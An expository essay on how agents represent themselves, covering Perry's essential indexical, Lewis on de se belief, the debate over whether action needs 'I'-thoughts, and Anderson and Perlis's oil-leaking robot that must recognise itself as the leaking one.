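# How Agents Represent Themselves and What It Costs to Act on That Representation

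## What a self-representation is and what converting it costs

A self-representation is any state inside an agent that stands for that agent. It may be a word such as "I", a name, an estimate of where the agent's limbs are, or a position on a map. Philosophers, roboticists, cognitive scientists and language model researchers all study such states, and the same difficulty recurs across their work. An agent can fail to act on a fact it holds about itself because the fact is in a form it cannot use for acting.

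For example, a walker might memorize a correct map of the hills around her, with every path, lake and hut in the right place. But the map doesn't mark where she is, so she can't work out from the map alone which way to step.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes a better-informed walker in the same trouble. A man who wrote a guide to the Desolation Wilderness stands beside Gilmore Lake and wants to get out. He knows that the best route from Gilmore Lake starts up the Mt. Tallac trail, and he knows the rest of the way to the road. He does not move because, for all he can tell, he is at Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake, looking at some other mountain. Then he comes to believe that "this is the Mt. Tallac trail and that is Gilmore Lake", and he sets off, though he has learned no new guidebook facts. Perry adds two lost campers who trust the same guidebook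 and disagree about where they are, even though they could mark exactly the same sentences in it as true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) warns against taking the map comparison too literally, because an agent can lose track of the time or of who it is as well as where it is. In one of Perry's examples, a professor knows that a meeting begins at noon but sits motionless in his office at noon, not realising that it is noon now. In Perry's best-known example, a supermarket shopper follows a trail of sugar without realising that he is the shopper whose cart is leaking it.

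### From a mark on the map to a step

Suppose the walker recognises the outflow of a reservoir and puts herself on the map there. She now has a self-representation, the mark, and she wants to reach a hut that lies one kilometre further east and one kilometre further north. The hut is therefore to the north-east, on a bearing of 45 degrees clockwise from north. Her legs still have nothing to work with. They need the size and direction of a turn, and that depends on which way she is facing:

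turn = bearing of the goal − present heading

If she faces due east, her heading is 90 degrees, and 45 − 90 gives −45, so she turns 45 degrees to the left and walks about 1.4 kilometres. If she faces north, with the mark and the hut unchanged, she turns 45 degrees to the right.

An agent's action system is the part that selects and carries out its actions. The walker's action system accepts turns and distances as input. A conversion is any process that puts a self-representation into a form the action system can use. The walker does this by glancing at the sun or a compass to get a heading, then doing a subtraction. The conversion cost is the effort this process requires, whether beforehand or at the time, and any mistakes it leads to afterwards.

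Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, apply a similar requirement to rats. The way rats search mazes is easiest to explain if they have some form of mental map that includes places they cannot currently sense. Brinck and Gärdenfors argue that a creature could not plan or act if all its representations were of this kind, independent of its present situation. The rat must also represent its own present location on the map to have a starting point for its route.

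Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, likens self-location to the red dot on a map and notes that an agent has to continually re-establish the links between what it perceives and what is on its map, as it moves and as its surroundings change. The printed dot on a trailhead board can stay accurate for years because the board doesn't move, but a walker has to keep updating hers because it is out of date after a few steps.

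### One route in two formats

The content of a representation is what it represents as being so, for instance that the hut lies north-east of the outflow. Its format is the form in which it does this, such as a sentence, a map or a set of joint angles. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill illustrates the difference in his lecture notes *Appendix: Representational Format* with a stranger who offers you two routes to the central station of an unfamiliar city. Two routes drawn as lines on one map differ in content but share a format. If the stranger gives one of those routes as a list of instructions instead, its format changes and its content stays the same. Format is also distinct from medium, which is whether the map is on paper or on a screen, or whether the instructions are spoken or written.

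Suppose someone reads you the directions aloud, shows you a line on a map, and asks whether the two routes are the same, without letting you walk them or imagine walking them. You could be able to follow either one and still not be able to answer immediately, because you first have to translate "second left after the bridge" into a spot on the map where one line leaves another. Butterfill claims more generally that an agent can straightforwardly combine two representations in an inference only when they share a format. A format also limits what an agent can represent in it. For example, a sentence can easily say that there could not be a mountain with an inaccessible summit, but no map can show this.

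Converting one representation into another can take a lot of work even when no information is missing. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, modelled problem-solving systems that had the same information in two forms, as sentences in sequence and as diagrams indexed by location in a plane. Diagrams typically display things that are only implicit in the sentences, and a system working from sentences has to compute them, sometimes with great effort. For example, a reader can work out which hut is nearest the lake from a hundred sentences about the huts' positions, but can see it directly on a map. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) explains that a computer can store the same data in several encodings, each better suited to some kinds of processing than to others. The lecture slides *intention and motor representation*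 give the example of a format that makes landmarks quick to identify but is slow to translate into compass directions.

Some pairs of formats may differ more than maps and sentences do. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* that a motor representation, which specifies a movement's outcome in the form that controls the movement, cannot serve as a premise or conclusion in practical reasoning.

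Translation alone does not help the lost walker, however. She would be just as lost with a thousand true sentences about paths and lakes as with her unmarked map, because neither is tied to the occasion on which she uses it.

### "I", "here" and beliefs about oneself

Language has expressions for this called indexicals, such as "I", "here", "now" and "today", whose reference depends on who uses them, where or when. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher". The sentence has the same dictionary meaning both times, but if Mary is a philosopher and John is not, only Mary speaks truly.

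David Kaplan, in *Demonstratives* (1989), accounts for this by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. The word "I" has a fixed rule, that it refers to the speaker or writer, and Kaplan calls this rule its character. On a particular occasion the rule picks out a particular person, and Kaplan calls that person the word's content. (This is a narrower sense of "content" than the one that contrasts with format.) Character can then be written as a function from contexts to contents:

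character of "I": context → the agent of that context

The function returns Mary in Mary's context and John in John's. Competent speakers know this rule, but they may not know what it picks out. Kaplan points out that someone can say "here" on two occasions without recognising that the place is the same.

Kaplan follows Perry in holding that the rule matters more for explaining behaviour than the person it picks out. A man sees, reflected in a window, someone whose trousers appear to be on fire. "His pants are on fire" and "My pants are on fire" may be about the same man, but what he does next depends on which of them he thinks. Kaplan also imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose upbringing and brain states are perfectly matched. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was", but only Castor is right, although their inner states are the same. An observer who knew only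 those inner states could predict what each twin would say, but would need the context to work out whom each was talking about.

A de se belief is a belief about oneself that one recognises as being about oneself. The story of Oedipus shows why the definition requires this recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) recounts that Oedipus at first thinks a prophecy concerns the son of Laius and Jocasta, and only later realises that he himself is its subject. Both beliefs are about Oedipus, but only the later one is de se.

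The term comes from Lewis (1979), *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, which defines de se belief exactly, as ascribing a property to oneself. Lewis treats a property as a set of possible individuals and a proposition as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. He counts ordinary belief about the world as the special case in which the property belongs to all of a world's inhabitants or to none. For example, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Being in aisle five of a library, however, is a property that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack, so no set of worlds corresponds to it.

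The argument that such beliefs are a real addition rests on a story about two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each god therefore has something left to learn, even though he already knows every true proposition. The argument works only if this situation is possible. Lewis thinks it surely is, and suggests that the gods may see every part of their world equally well, so that neither can tell from his viewpoint which god he is.

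Lewis also uses a less strange example than the gods, which he borrows from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library and has read both his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Lewis remarks that the library has plenty of books but no little maps with a dot marked "location of this map". The books may still convince Lingens that exactly one person in the world is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. But he can work out who and where he is only because he also sees the shelves himself, and a belief about what is in front of him is already a belief about his own situation. On Lewis's account, reading can extend beliefs of that kind but can never produce the first one. Similarly, the walker has to look up from her map to mark her position on it.

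### What a conversion can cost

Five kinds of cost turn up when agents make such conversions. All of them can happen to people with maps.

| Cost | Counted in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | seconds or minutes | The walker stops for a minute to match the lake in front of her to one on the map. |
| Computation | operations | She subtracts her heading from a bearing at every junction. |
| Added error | degrees or metres | A bearing two degrees out puts her about 35 metres off course after a kilometre. |
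| Training data | examples | A beginner compares many real slopes with their contour lines before she can read a new one. |
| Failed actions | failures per attempt | Perry's hiker knows the way out and stands still. |

Minutes spent at the lakeside, metres off course and practice slopes have no common unit. Anyone who wants a single total must first decide how many metres off course are as bad as a lost minute, and the answer on a summer morning differs from the answer an hour before dark.

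An agent can also reduce one cost by accepting more of another. Taking a second bearing adds a minute but reduces the error. Practice beforehand shortens every later stop, so an expert map-reader seems to find her place without effort because she did most of the work years earlier. Measuring only one cost can make a conversion appear to have no cost when the agent has incurred a different one.

### Four questions for every case

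The same four questions apply to a walker, a rat, a robot or a language model.

1. What stands for the agent?
2. What form does its action system accept?
3. What converts the one into the other?
4. What does the conversion cost?

For the walker at the reservoir, the answers are, in order, a mark on the map with a heading; turns and distances; a look around followed by a subtraction; and a minute or so, with some risk of setting off at the wrong angle. The questions also distinguish failures that look alike from outside. Nothing in the guidebook stands for Perry's hiker, so he has no answer to the first question until he recognises the lake. Lingens has read the name "Rudolf Lingens" many times, and it stands for him, but he has no way to convert it until he connects the name with what he sees around him.

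Answering these four questions does not settle whether the agent is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which everyone has a letter from B to Z printed on the chest and the letter A printed on the inside of the wrist. People use the chest letters to report what others do and "A" to report what they do themselves. Their "A" follows the same rule as "I", since it refers to whoever uses it. Anscombe argues that these people might still lack self-consciousness, because each could report what A does without thinking of those actions as his or her own. Some philosophers reply that the rule for "I" was only meant to fix what the word refers to. So they accept that following the rule does not explain self-consciousness.

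For animals, the disagreement is partly about what to call the ability. Brinck and Gärdenfors hold that acting on a map requires "indexical self-awareness", in which a creature experiences itself as located in space and time. They add that a rat may be able to mark its present place without being able to imagine itself elsewhere or wish it were nearer the food. Someone who doubts that the rat experiences anything can still accept their account of how it finds its way through the maze, and would give the same four answers.

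## Perry's shopper: whether acting requires the thought "I"

The lost hiker and the late professor come from a paper that opens with a story set in a supermarket. Perry describes following a trail of sugar on the floor, pushing his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he is making a mess. The trail gets thicker with every lap, but Perry never catches up. Eventually he realises that he is the shopper he has been chasing, and he stops and rearranges the sack in his own cart.

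Perry correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he later came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". He calls this "I" an essential indexical because the explanation fails if another expression for him replaces it. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". He adds that believing "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained his stopping just as well, provided he believed that he was de Gaulle.

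### Why no other description will do

A longer description cannot replace "I" any more than a name can. Perry imagines having thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. He would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have been wrong about the beard and the store, if he had shaved, forgotten about it and gone to the A & P instead. His belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would then have been false, but his belief that he himself was making a mess would have been true, so they are different beliefs.

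Picking out the right man by sight doesn't help either. With mirrors at both ends of the counter, Perry might see a reflection of his own reflection and take it for the messy shopper on the far side. If he pointed and said, "He is making a mess," he would have a true belief about the right person, but he would push his cart faster to catch up with that man instead of checking his own cart.

Even if "I am making a mess" expresses something that is true for some people at some times and false for others, another shopper can believe that it is true for Perry at that moment and have no reason to touch her own cart.

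Perry's solution is to separate what someone believes from the state in which they believe it. Well-meaning shoppers who see spilled sugar and are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same belief state, which leads them to check their carts. They believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. Someone can also hold a single belief through several states. The professor believes of noon that it is when his meeting begins, first in a way he would express with "the meeting will begin", then with "is beginning" and finally with "has begun". As his state changes, he goes from preparing to walking down the hall to apologising. Rip Van Winkle's states fail to change with time. He wakes in the ones he fell asleep in twenty years earlier, and so falsely believes that he is a young man.

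Several things represent Perry during the chase, including the description "the shopper with the torn sack" and the figure in the mirror. His action system needs something closer to "the sack in this cart is leaking". He circles the counter several times, spilling a lot of sugar, before he gets from one kind of representation to the other. Philosophers still disagree about what produces this change, and in particular about whether it has to be an "I" thought.

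### Two gods and the property of being one of them

Lewis responded to similar cases by changing what beliefs have as their objects. His two gods know every true proposition about their world, and neither knows which god he is. If the objects of belief are properties, the missing knowledge has somewhere to go. The change also loses nothing, because each proposition has exactly one property to match it:

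proposition P → the property of inhabiting a world where P is true

Not every property corresponds to a proposition. Lewis pictures a believer as locating himself in a population spread across space, time and possible worlds. Learning a proposition rules out whole worlds, along with everyone in them. The two gods have ruled out every world except the one they both live in. Learning "I live on the tallest mountain" would tell a god which of the two he is, which no proposition can do.

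This argument is about knowledge and does not by itself show that the gods cannot act. In Lewis's own example they do act, since one throws manna and the other throws thunderbolts, though neither knows which he throws. Lewis also takes for granted the step from belief to movement. He recognizes that the man in Kaplan's window example might ascribe burning trousers to himself without knowing it. He answers that the man knowingly ascribes to himself only the property of watching someone whose trousers are on fire. In *Modeling De Se Belief*, Molyneux and Teller agree that this separates the two beliefs, but they object that Lewis never explains what it takes for an agent to knowingly ascribe a property to itself, which is what needed explaining.

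### François without "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, defend the thesis of their book *The Inessential Indexical*, that indexical thoughts are not essential for action. They attack what they call the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim, which holds that any explanation of an action that mentions no indexical thought is necessarily incomplete because it lacks an indexical. They compare two explanations of their main example, in which François ducks under a table just before someone shoots at him.

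| | With "I" | With the name only |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | François is about to be shot, and I am François, so I am about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Means | Ducking under the table will save me | Ducking under the table will save François |
| Result | I duck | François ducks |

They hold that the explanation in the right-hand column is complete. The claim they reject covers every possible action, so they need only one possible agent who acts without "I"-thoughts, and they offer several. In one story a helpful god causes all movement. When the god sees that François believes François is in danger and wants François to be safe, she sends him under the table. A less helpful god would wait until he also believed "I am François", but the god doesn't have to be like that. In another, an absent-minded executive called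 Jeeve Stobs says "Beer!" and assistants find one and bring it to him, so he never has to know where he or the beer is.

Cappelen and Dever's most concrete example of an agent is Robbie the Robot. Robbie has a map of objects in earth-centred coordinates, built from cameras, microphones and GPS. He appears on the map as one more object, labelled "R". When the program "put book on table" runs, he finds the book nearest to R, moves to close the gap between R and the book, and carries the book to the table. Cappelen and Dever then give him target maps to bring about, so that he pursues goals of his own. They argue that he puts the book on the table without knowing, in any sense, which object he is.

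The sceptics also have a diagnosis of why Perry's cases looked special. Swapping one name for another can spoil an explanation too. Someone who wants to meet Superman and believes that Clark Kent is in the next room may stay in her chair. Morgan (2023) compares the sceptics' view of "I"-thoughts to the remark that mammals native to Wyoming or France have important things in common, such as warm blood, but only the things that all mammals have in common.

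In *Demystifying the Myth*, De Ponte replies on Perry's behalf that the comparison with names covers only half of his cases. It covers those in which people think the same thing in different ways, as when Perry thinks of himself first as "the shopper with the torn sack" and then as "I". It leaves out those in which people think different things in the same way. If a hundred shoppers each think "I am making a mess", they have a hundred different beliefs, and each checks a different cart. If they all think "John Perry is making a mess", they all have a belief about one man, and ninety-nine of them go looking for him. Names have no counterpart to the pattern with "I", so "I" does differ from a name, but this difference does not show that nobody could act without thinking "I".

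### Believing all of it and sitting still

*Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, a 2024 survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the replies to Cappelen and Dever and leaves open whether acting requires the thought "I". José Luis Bermúdez's reply has two premises.

1. No explanation of an action is complete if an agent could have every belief and desire it mentions and still not act.
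2. An agent could have every belief and desire in an impersonal explanation and still not act, because he believes that he is not the person it mentions.

Impersonal explanations are therefore incomplete. François could accept everything in the right-hand column and still think that the man at the next table is François. He would then shout a warning and stay where he was.

Daniel Morgan rejects the second premise. *Understanding 'I'*, a review of Bermúdez's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, states that premise for every impersonal explanation, so a single exception defeats it. Morgan's exception uses what Ruth Millikan calls an active self-name, an inner name for oneself that is connected directly to one's abilities to act. If "François" is such a name in François's own thinking, then believing that he is not François means believing that he is not himself, and it is doubtful whether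 that makes sense. The objection works only for a name with this connection. François may also know his name from his passport, and the example of the man at the next table still works for that name.

Ofra Magidor objects to the first premise. Two people with the same beliefs may act differently because of how their bodies work, and someone with every reason to duck may be paralysed or weak-willed. By the first premise, no explanation of any action is complete, including those that contain "I". Bermúdez could exclude such obstacles from the premise, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the sceptic can then say that "I am not François" is also an obstacle. The dispute is about whether that belief gets in the way of a complete explanation or shows that the explanation was incomplete, so Bermúdez's argument cannot settle it.

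Morgan thinks that a parallel argument about time does succeed. Perry's professor has beliefs about noon but sits still because he does not think that it is noon now. The sceptic has no equivalent of the active self-name to explain this case. It is implausible that any fixed item in thought could replace "now", because noon is the present for only a moment, whereas François remains François all his life. In later work, Morgan also defends the need for first-person thought more generally, and criticises Millikan's position as part of that defence.

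### The same beliefs and different actions

Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre start from two people instead of one. In Ninan's example, a bear attacks A while B looks on. Both believe that the bear is attacking A and want A to survive, but A curls up in a ball and B runs away. Ninan relies on the principle that people with the same relevant beliefs and desires will, other things being equal, do the same thing. Since A and B act differently, they must differ in some belief or desire, and the obvious difference is that only A thinks "the bear is attacking me".

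Cappelen and Dever answer with the Action Inventory Model, in which every agent has a stock of actions it can perform. An agent forms intentions about all sorts of people, but an intention leads to movement only when it matches an action in that agent's stock. A and B both have reason to bring about the action "A curls up", but only A can perform it. Magidor similarly says that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs and Jill runs by lifting Jill's. Cappelen and Dever call the model a "proof of concept", meaning that an agent could work this way whether or not people do.

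Ninan objects that curling up is also an action, and both A and B can do it. If they share every relevant belief and desire, the inventory does not explain why only A curls up. Cappelen and Dever reply that beliefs and desires need not explain every difference between people's actions. For instance, two people with the same beliefs and desires may differ in whether what they do is dangerous, because one of them is in a more dangerous place. This reply is not convincing for curling up, because danger depends on the surroundings, while whether someone curls up or runs depends on what he is trying to do, which beliefs and desires ought to explain if they explain anything.

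Torre describes a case in which two people can bring about the same action but still act differently. David's trousers catch fire while Susan stands nearby. He stops, drops and rolls, and she runs for an extinguisher. Torre then supposes that Susan, without knowing it, has a magical power to make David stop, drop and roll. "David stops, drops and rolls" is now in her inventory as well as his, and she has the same reasons to bring it about, but she still runs for the extinguisher. Torre concludes that for an agent to perform an action, she must believe, in the first person, that it is open to her.

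Cappelen and Dever agree that such a case is possible, but they deny that anyone needs the belief Torre describes. A runner midway through an ultramarathon may be certain that she cannot finish and finish anyway. They then alter Torre's case so that David does not believe he can stop, drop and roll either, and claim that he and Susan now match in all their beliefs, including first-person ones. But their beliefs still differ, because David believes that his own trousers are on fire and Susan doesn't believe that about hers.

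A second example from Cappelen and Dever avoids this difficulty. David and Susan enter a race. Each could run or skip through it, but neither has any belief about being able to do so. David runs and Susan skips out of habit. Infants come across some of their abilities by flailing about, and the rewards make them likely to try the same sort of thing again, whether or not they form a belief about what they can do. Susan does not use her magic because she is not in the habit of using it. Cappelen and Dever present this as only the beginning of an explanation, and it moves the question from beliefs to whatever mechanism puts an agent's goals into effect.

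### A creature on a line

Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, examines that mechanism more closely. Prosser imagines a creature living on a single line, which catches its food by shooting out its tongue when a morsel is exactly one metre away. An observer who wanted to predict the strike would have to know two positions:

distance = position of the morsel − position of the creature

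The creature itself needs only one quantity. If it uses echoes, for example, it can strike when an echo returns after about six milliseconds, the time sound takes to travel a metre through air and back. Even if it saw its own position in a reflection, it would have no use for that information. Prosser calls a representation first-person redundant when it concerns a relation between the agent and something else, but the agent can use it without representing itself. For a person reaching for a cup, "The cup is to the left" is first-person redundant, but "The cup is to Simon's left" is not.

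A regress argument is meant to show that people cannot act without such representations. Write R(S, o) for the information that a person S stands in some relation to an object o, with S explicitly represented, and R({S}, o) for the redundant version with the same content. If S has only R(S, o), S is in the same position as anyone else who wants S to touch o. Other people would have to do something to S, such as push S's arm, and to do that they would have to know their own relation to S. So S needs a further representation, of S's relation to S. If this one is also explicit, S is still in the same position as anyone else and needs another. The regress ends only when S has a representation of the redundant kind.

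Lewis's gods illustrate the result. Each knows every fact of the form "S stands in relation R to o", including the facts about himself. Prosser says such knowledge supplies "the right information" but not "in the right form".

Prosser mentions Ian Waterman, whose situation may be close to the one the regress describes. At 19, Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position from the neck down, though he was not paralysed. With great difficulty, he learned to compensate in part by watching his limbs to see how they were arranged. He may have to act on his own body somewhat as he would act on another object.

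Prosser limits the conclusion to a class of actions that people commonly perform, and allows that a god might act just by specifying how the world should be. So the argument does not rule out François's helpful god. Prosser also agrees with the sceptics that indexicals themselves are not essential. Words such as "left" and "near" are egocentric, because they describe how things relate to a particular agent, but they are not indexicals.

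Robbie is a harder test because he uses no magic. His map represents him explicitly, under the label "R". But to move him to the book, his program has to work out a direction and a distance and send current to his motors. By then, "R" has dropped out of the calculation, leaving something like "three metres ahead", which is first-person redundant. Prosser's argument can allow for this, since it does not require the agent to be conscious of such representations.

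Cappelen and Dever would warn against finding a representation wherever an agent responds correctly. A baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that a certain mathematical quantity stays constant, but needs no conscious or unconscious representation of that quantity. Prosser's test for a representation is whether the agent can be mistaken. Robbie passes because he walks past the book if the stored direction is wrong. So Cappelen and Dever seem right that his label "R" is not an "I"-thought, and Prosser seems right that the label alone does not move him.

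### Intending to duck

Other philosophers, including Matthew Babb and Olav Gjelsvik, look for the first person in intention. Gjelsvik uses an account of intentional agency to argue against the sceptics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central idea is that practical reasoning is reasoning about what one will do oneself. It ends in an intention, which succeeds only if the person who has it acts. François's belief that ducking will save François does not bear on the question "What shall I do?" until he adds that he is François.

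This shows that "François ducks" is a poor statement of what François intends. There are two ways to correct it. He might intend that *he himself* duck, which contains a first-person element, or he might simply intend *to duck*, which mentions nobody. The encyclopedia entry points out that defenders of the first person have to rule out the second option. That looks difficult. An intention to duck can succeed only if the person who has it ducks, but this may be due to what intending is, without any representation of the agent in what he intends. "To duck" would then leave the agent out for the same reason "to the left" does, which is that the agent's own body is the only one either can guide.

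Molyneux and Teller describe a case that separates acting on oneself from acting for oneself. Perry works for a lottery, learns that a Mr. Perry has won, and posts the winnings to the address on file without realising that he is the winner. He has sent money to himself, although he has no de se belief about having won. Had he known, he would have sent it in a different spirit, because he would then have been acting in his own interest. In both versions, to get the envelope into the postbox he needs to know how far the slot is from his hand, which he cannot learn from the name on the envelope.

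### The function of the first person

Perry himself does not now hold that acting requires the word "I". In a 2011 remark that Molyneux and Teller quote, he says it requires "the function that the first person performs", and not really the first person itself. His example is a child, Eloise, who refers to herself by name. Molyneux and Teller add Tarzan, who says "Tarzan hungry!" and means that he himself is. His "Tarzan" does not follow the rule for "I", because it still refers to him when other people say it. Molyneux and Teller also describe a case in which the word is present without the function. A philosopher with amnesia reads about a missing philosopher and hopes that the poor man will return to his work. After recovering, he can report that he had hoped, without knowing he was thinking of himself, that "I would return to my life of philosophy."

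Molyneux and Teller think Perry changed his mind, but Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says that readers had misunderstood him. He writes that he had claimed that an indexical can convey information that other expressions for the same thing would not. When Jane tells her office-mate that the committee meets at noon and then rushes out saying that it meets now, only the word "now" lets him infer why she is leaving. Perry denies having claimed that Jane needed to think "now" in order to leave. De Ponte quotes a similar statement from Perry's 2019 book, which says that the explanation lay in the difference between what someone believes and how they believe it, and that indexicals merely displayed that difference.

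The 1979 paper gives some support to both readings. It describes beliefs about who and where one is as seeming "essentially indexical", which suggests the stronger reading. But it uses sentences with "I" to classify belief states, much as a doctor might use "it hurts here" to classify patients, and it leaves open what the states are made of.

Perry now appeals to the way perception and action work instead of to an inner word. In his example, he is sitting at a table in a bar and sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer. He learns something about the waiter and the mug, and also that there is a beer in front of him. He then reaches out, picks it up and drinks. Seeing the mug is a way of finding out about his own surroundings, and reaching is a way of affecting them. He doesn't have to represent whose surroundings they are, because his eyes and arms belong to the same body.

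### What is left for a theory of format

Cappelen and Dever also imagine gods who make something happen simply by intending it, and such a god would seem to need no conversion. François, Stobs and Robbie can do without "I"-thoughts because somebody else has done the work of conversion for them. François relies on a god, Stobs on the people on his payroll, and Robbie on programmers who connected the label "R" to the motors of one particular body. If the programmers copied Robbie's software into a second robot, and that robot kept tracking the first one's position under "R", it would set off in the wrong direction. They would have to change the label's connections for every robot they built. A creature that responds to what is ahead of it or to its left needs no such adjustment, so the same design works in any number of bodies. Perry makes this point about animals, arguing that evolution could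 hardly have worked without designs that serve millions of creatures in different places.

A theory of format also has to explain what an agent adds when it goes from a third-person representation to a first-person one. Prosser holds that no simple procedure leads automatically from one to the other, even though both represent the same state of affairs. Yet people make the transition all the time. The walker on the hillside gets her heading from a compass, and then she only has to subtract. It is less clear what the shopper gets. He may notice a torn sack a few inches from his hands, or reason that nobody else has been round the counter so often. In either case, he has to connect a description he already had with something he can reach.

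Some of these connections last longer than others. A name can be connected to a body once and keep working for as long as the body does, so all the work of connecting it may come at the beginning. No name for a time stays connected to the present. A professor who learns that it is now noon can use that discovery for about a minute, and he has to check the clock again before his next meeting.

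## The leaking robot: a name connected to the controls

A robot can have the same problem as Perry's shopper. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness* (2005), imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. It sees the oil on the floor and stores the sentence "Some robot is leaking oil". JP-B4 must then discover that it is the leaking robot, and this discovery has to send JP-B4, not its neighbour KQ-C5, to the repair shop. They begin with the trip to the shop and assume for now that the right sentence has somehow got into the robot's memory.

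### Two versions of the repair program

JP-B4 keeps its beliefs as sentences in a store called a knowledge base. ("Belief" here means no more than such a sentence.) Two of its rules apply to any robot x:

x is leaking oil → x needs repair

x needs repair and is not at the repair shop → run the repair routine on x

In the first version of the program, the robot finds x, grabs it and tows it to the shop. The second version first checks whether x is "JP-B4". If it is, the robot drives to the shop. Otherwise, it finds, grabs and tows x as before.

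| Belief | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| "KQ-C5 is leaking oil" | Finds KQ-C5 and tows it to the shop | Finds KQ-C5 and tows it to the shop |
| "I am leaking oil" | Looks for a robot called "I" and can't find one | Looks for a robot called "I" and can't find one |
| "JP-B4 is leaking oil" | Goes looking for JP-B4 | Drives to the shop |

The first version works for every robot except the one running it. If the workshop had a mirror, JP-B4 might see its own reflection, identify it as the robot it was looking for, and try to grab the mirror.

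The word "I" fails in both versions because the program treats it like any other name. Anderson and Perlis then give the robot a perfect command of English pronouns. When JP-B4 reports its stored belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil", it says "I am leaking oil". When someone else says "I am tired", it stores the information that the speaker is tired. But storing a sentence that contains "I" still won't make the robot go to the shop.

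If the robot can also interpret its own speech, it could get around this by converting "I am leaking oil" in its knowledge base into "JP-B4 is leaking oil". It would say the first sentence aloud, hear it, work out that the speaker was JP-B4, and store the second. Then it would drive to the shop.

The spelling of the token is arbitrary. If a programmer wrote "I" in the test in place of "JP-B4", "I" would be the word that moved the robot. In the second version, the token "JP-B4" stands for the agent, while the action system accepts a command to drive to a place, which doesn't mention any robot. The test converts the token into the command, and when the robot acts this takes a single comparison between two character strings.

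### Three conditions for a self-token

A self-token is the internal symbol under which an agent files information about itself. For Anderson and Perlis, a token is a self-representation for JP-B4 if it meets three conditions:

1. JP-B4 uses the token to represent something.
2. The token represents JP-B4.
3. Whenever JP-B4 does something to an object that it picks out with this token, the object is in fact JP-B4.

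"The only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry, since he thinks of someone under that description and the description fits Perry himself. It fails the third, because when he tries to stop the bearded philosopher, he goes after somebody else. Anderson and Perlis heard of a similar failure from a rehabilitation centre in Annapolis, where some patients with brain damage who were told to put cream on their faces put it on their reflections in the bathroom mirror.

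How much an agent knows about something does not affect whether its token for that thing is a self-token. Even if JP-B4 had direct access to everything KQ-C5 perceives, and knew more about KQ-C5 than about itself, "KQ-C5" would still not be a self-token for JP-B4.

The third condition is demanding because it covers every action. In the second version of the program, only the repair routine has the test. If JP-B4 also had a washing routine without a test, it would respond to the belief "JP-B4 is dirty" by searching the workshop for JP-B4 instead of washing itself. Programmers could put a test in every routine, but they would have to remember to do so each time they wrote a new one.

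### How facts get filed under the right token

JP-B4 still has to get from "Some robot is leaking oil" to "JP-B4 is leaking oil". It might look down and see oil running over a metal torso, but it would have to know that the torso was its own. As with Perry and the bearded philosopher, a description would help only if JP-B4 already knew that the description applied to it. Anderson and Perlis conclude that some information must arrive already attached to the self-token, without the robot first having to identify itself.

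Some sensors make it easy to store readings under the right name. A joint-angle sensor in JP-B4's elbow measures only that elbow, so the designers can have the robot store every reading from it under "JP-B4". They can do the same with a GPS receiver, which gives only the robot's own location.

A camera picks up many robots, so the designers need a way to tell which of its information is about the robot itself. A robot that reaches for things already has to know where they are relative to itself, and the simplest way to give it this information is to put the robot at the origin of its visual coordinates. The visible object that contains the origin will then always be the robot's own body, so the designers can add a rule that files whatever is true of that object under "JP-B4."

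This rule works only if JP-B4 knows how its camera is mounted on its body. If the camera swivels, the robot needs the current angle to locate the origin. Parts of its body will also be out of sight much of the time. Anderson and Perlis remark that it would be strange for a robot to have to look for its arm and then check whether the arm belonged to the object at the origin. Joint sensors solve these problems by giving the positions of the camera and the arm. JP-B4 then knows where in its field of view its elbow should be, and if it sees oil dripping from that spot, it can store "JP-B4 is leaking oil" without further inference.

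None of this requires JP-B4 to judge which robot it is. Anderson and Perlis compare its situation to waking up in a laboratory and finding that you control a robot body. You would immediately take that body to be yours, however badly it matched your memories. They also imagine a 120-pound woman who wakes with the memories of a 300-pound football player. If she identified herself by description, then when she felt hungry she would go looking for the football player to feed him. They suggest that people also have a self-token, which receives input from touch and the sense of limb position, and that this is why people who feel an itch don't have to work out whose it is.

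Sorting also causes trouble in real robots. *Who's Talking?* (Brody, Perlis and Shamwell, 2015) describes a Baxter robot named Alice, programmed to respond to any sentence containing the word "Julia" by pointing at another robot, Julia, and saying "I see Julia and I am pointing at her". Alice did so, did it again a few seconds later, and kept repeating it. The microphone picked up everyone's speech, including Alice's own, so Alice treated each announcement as a new command.

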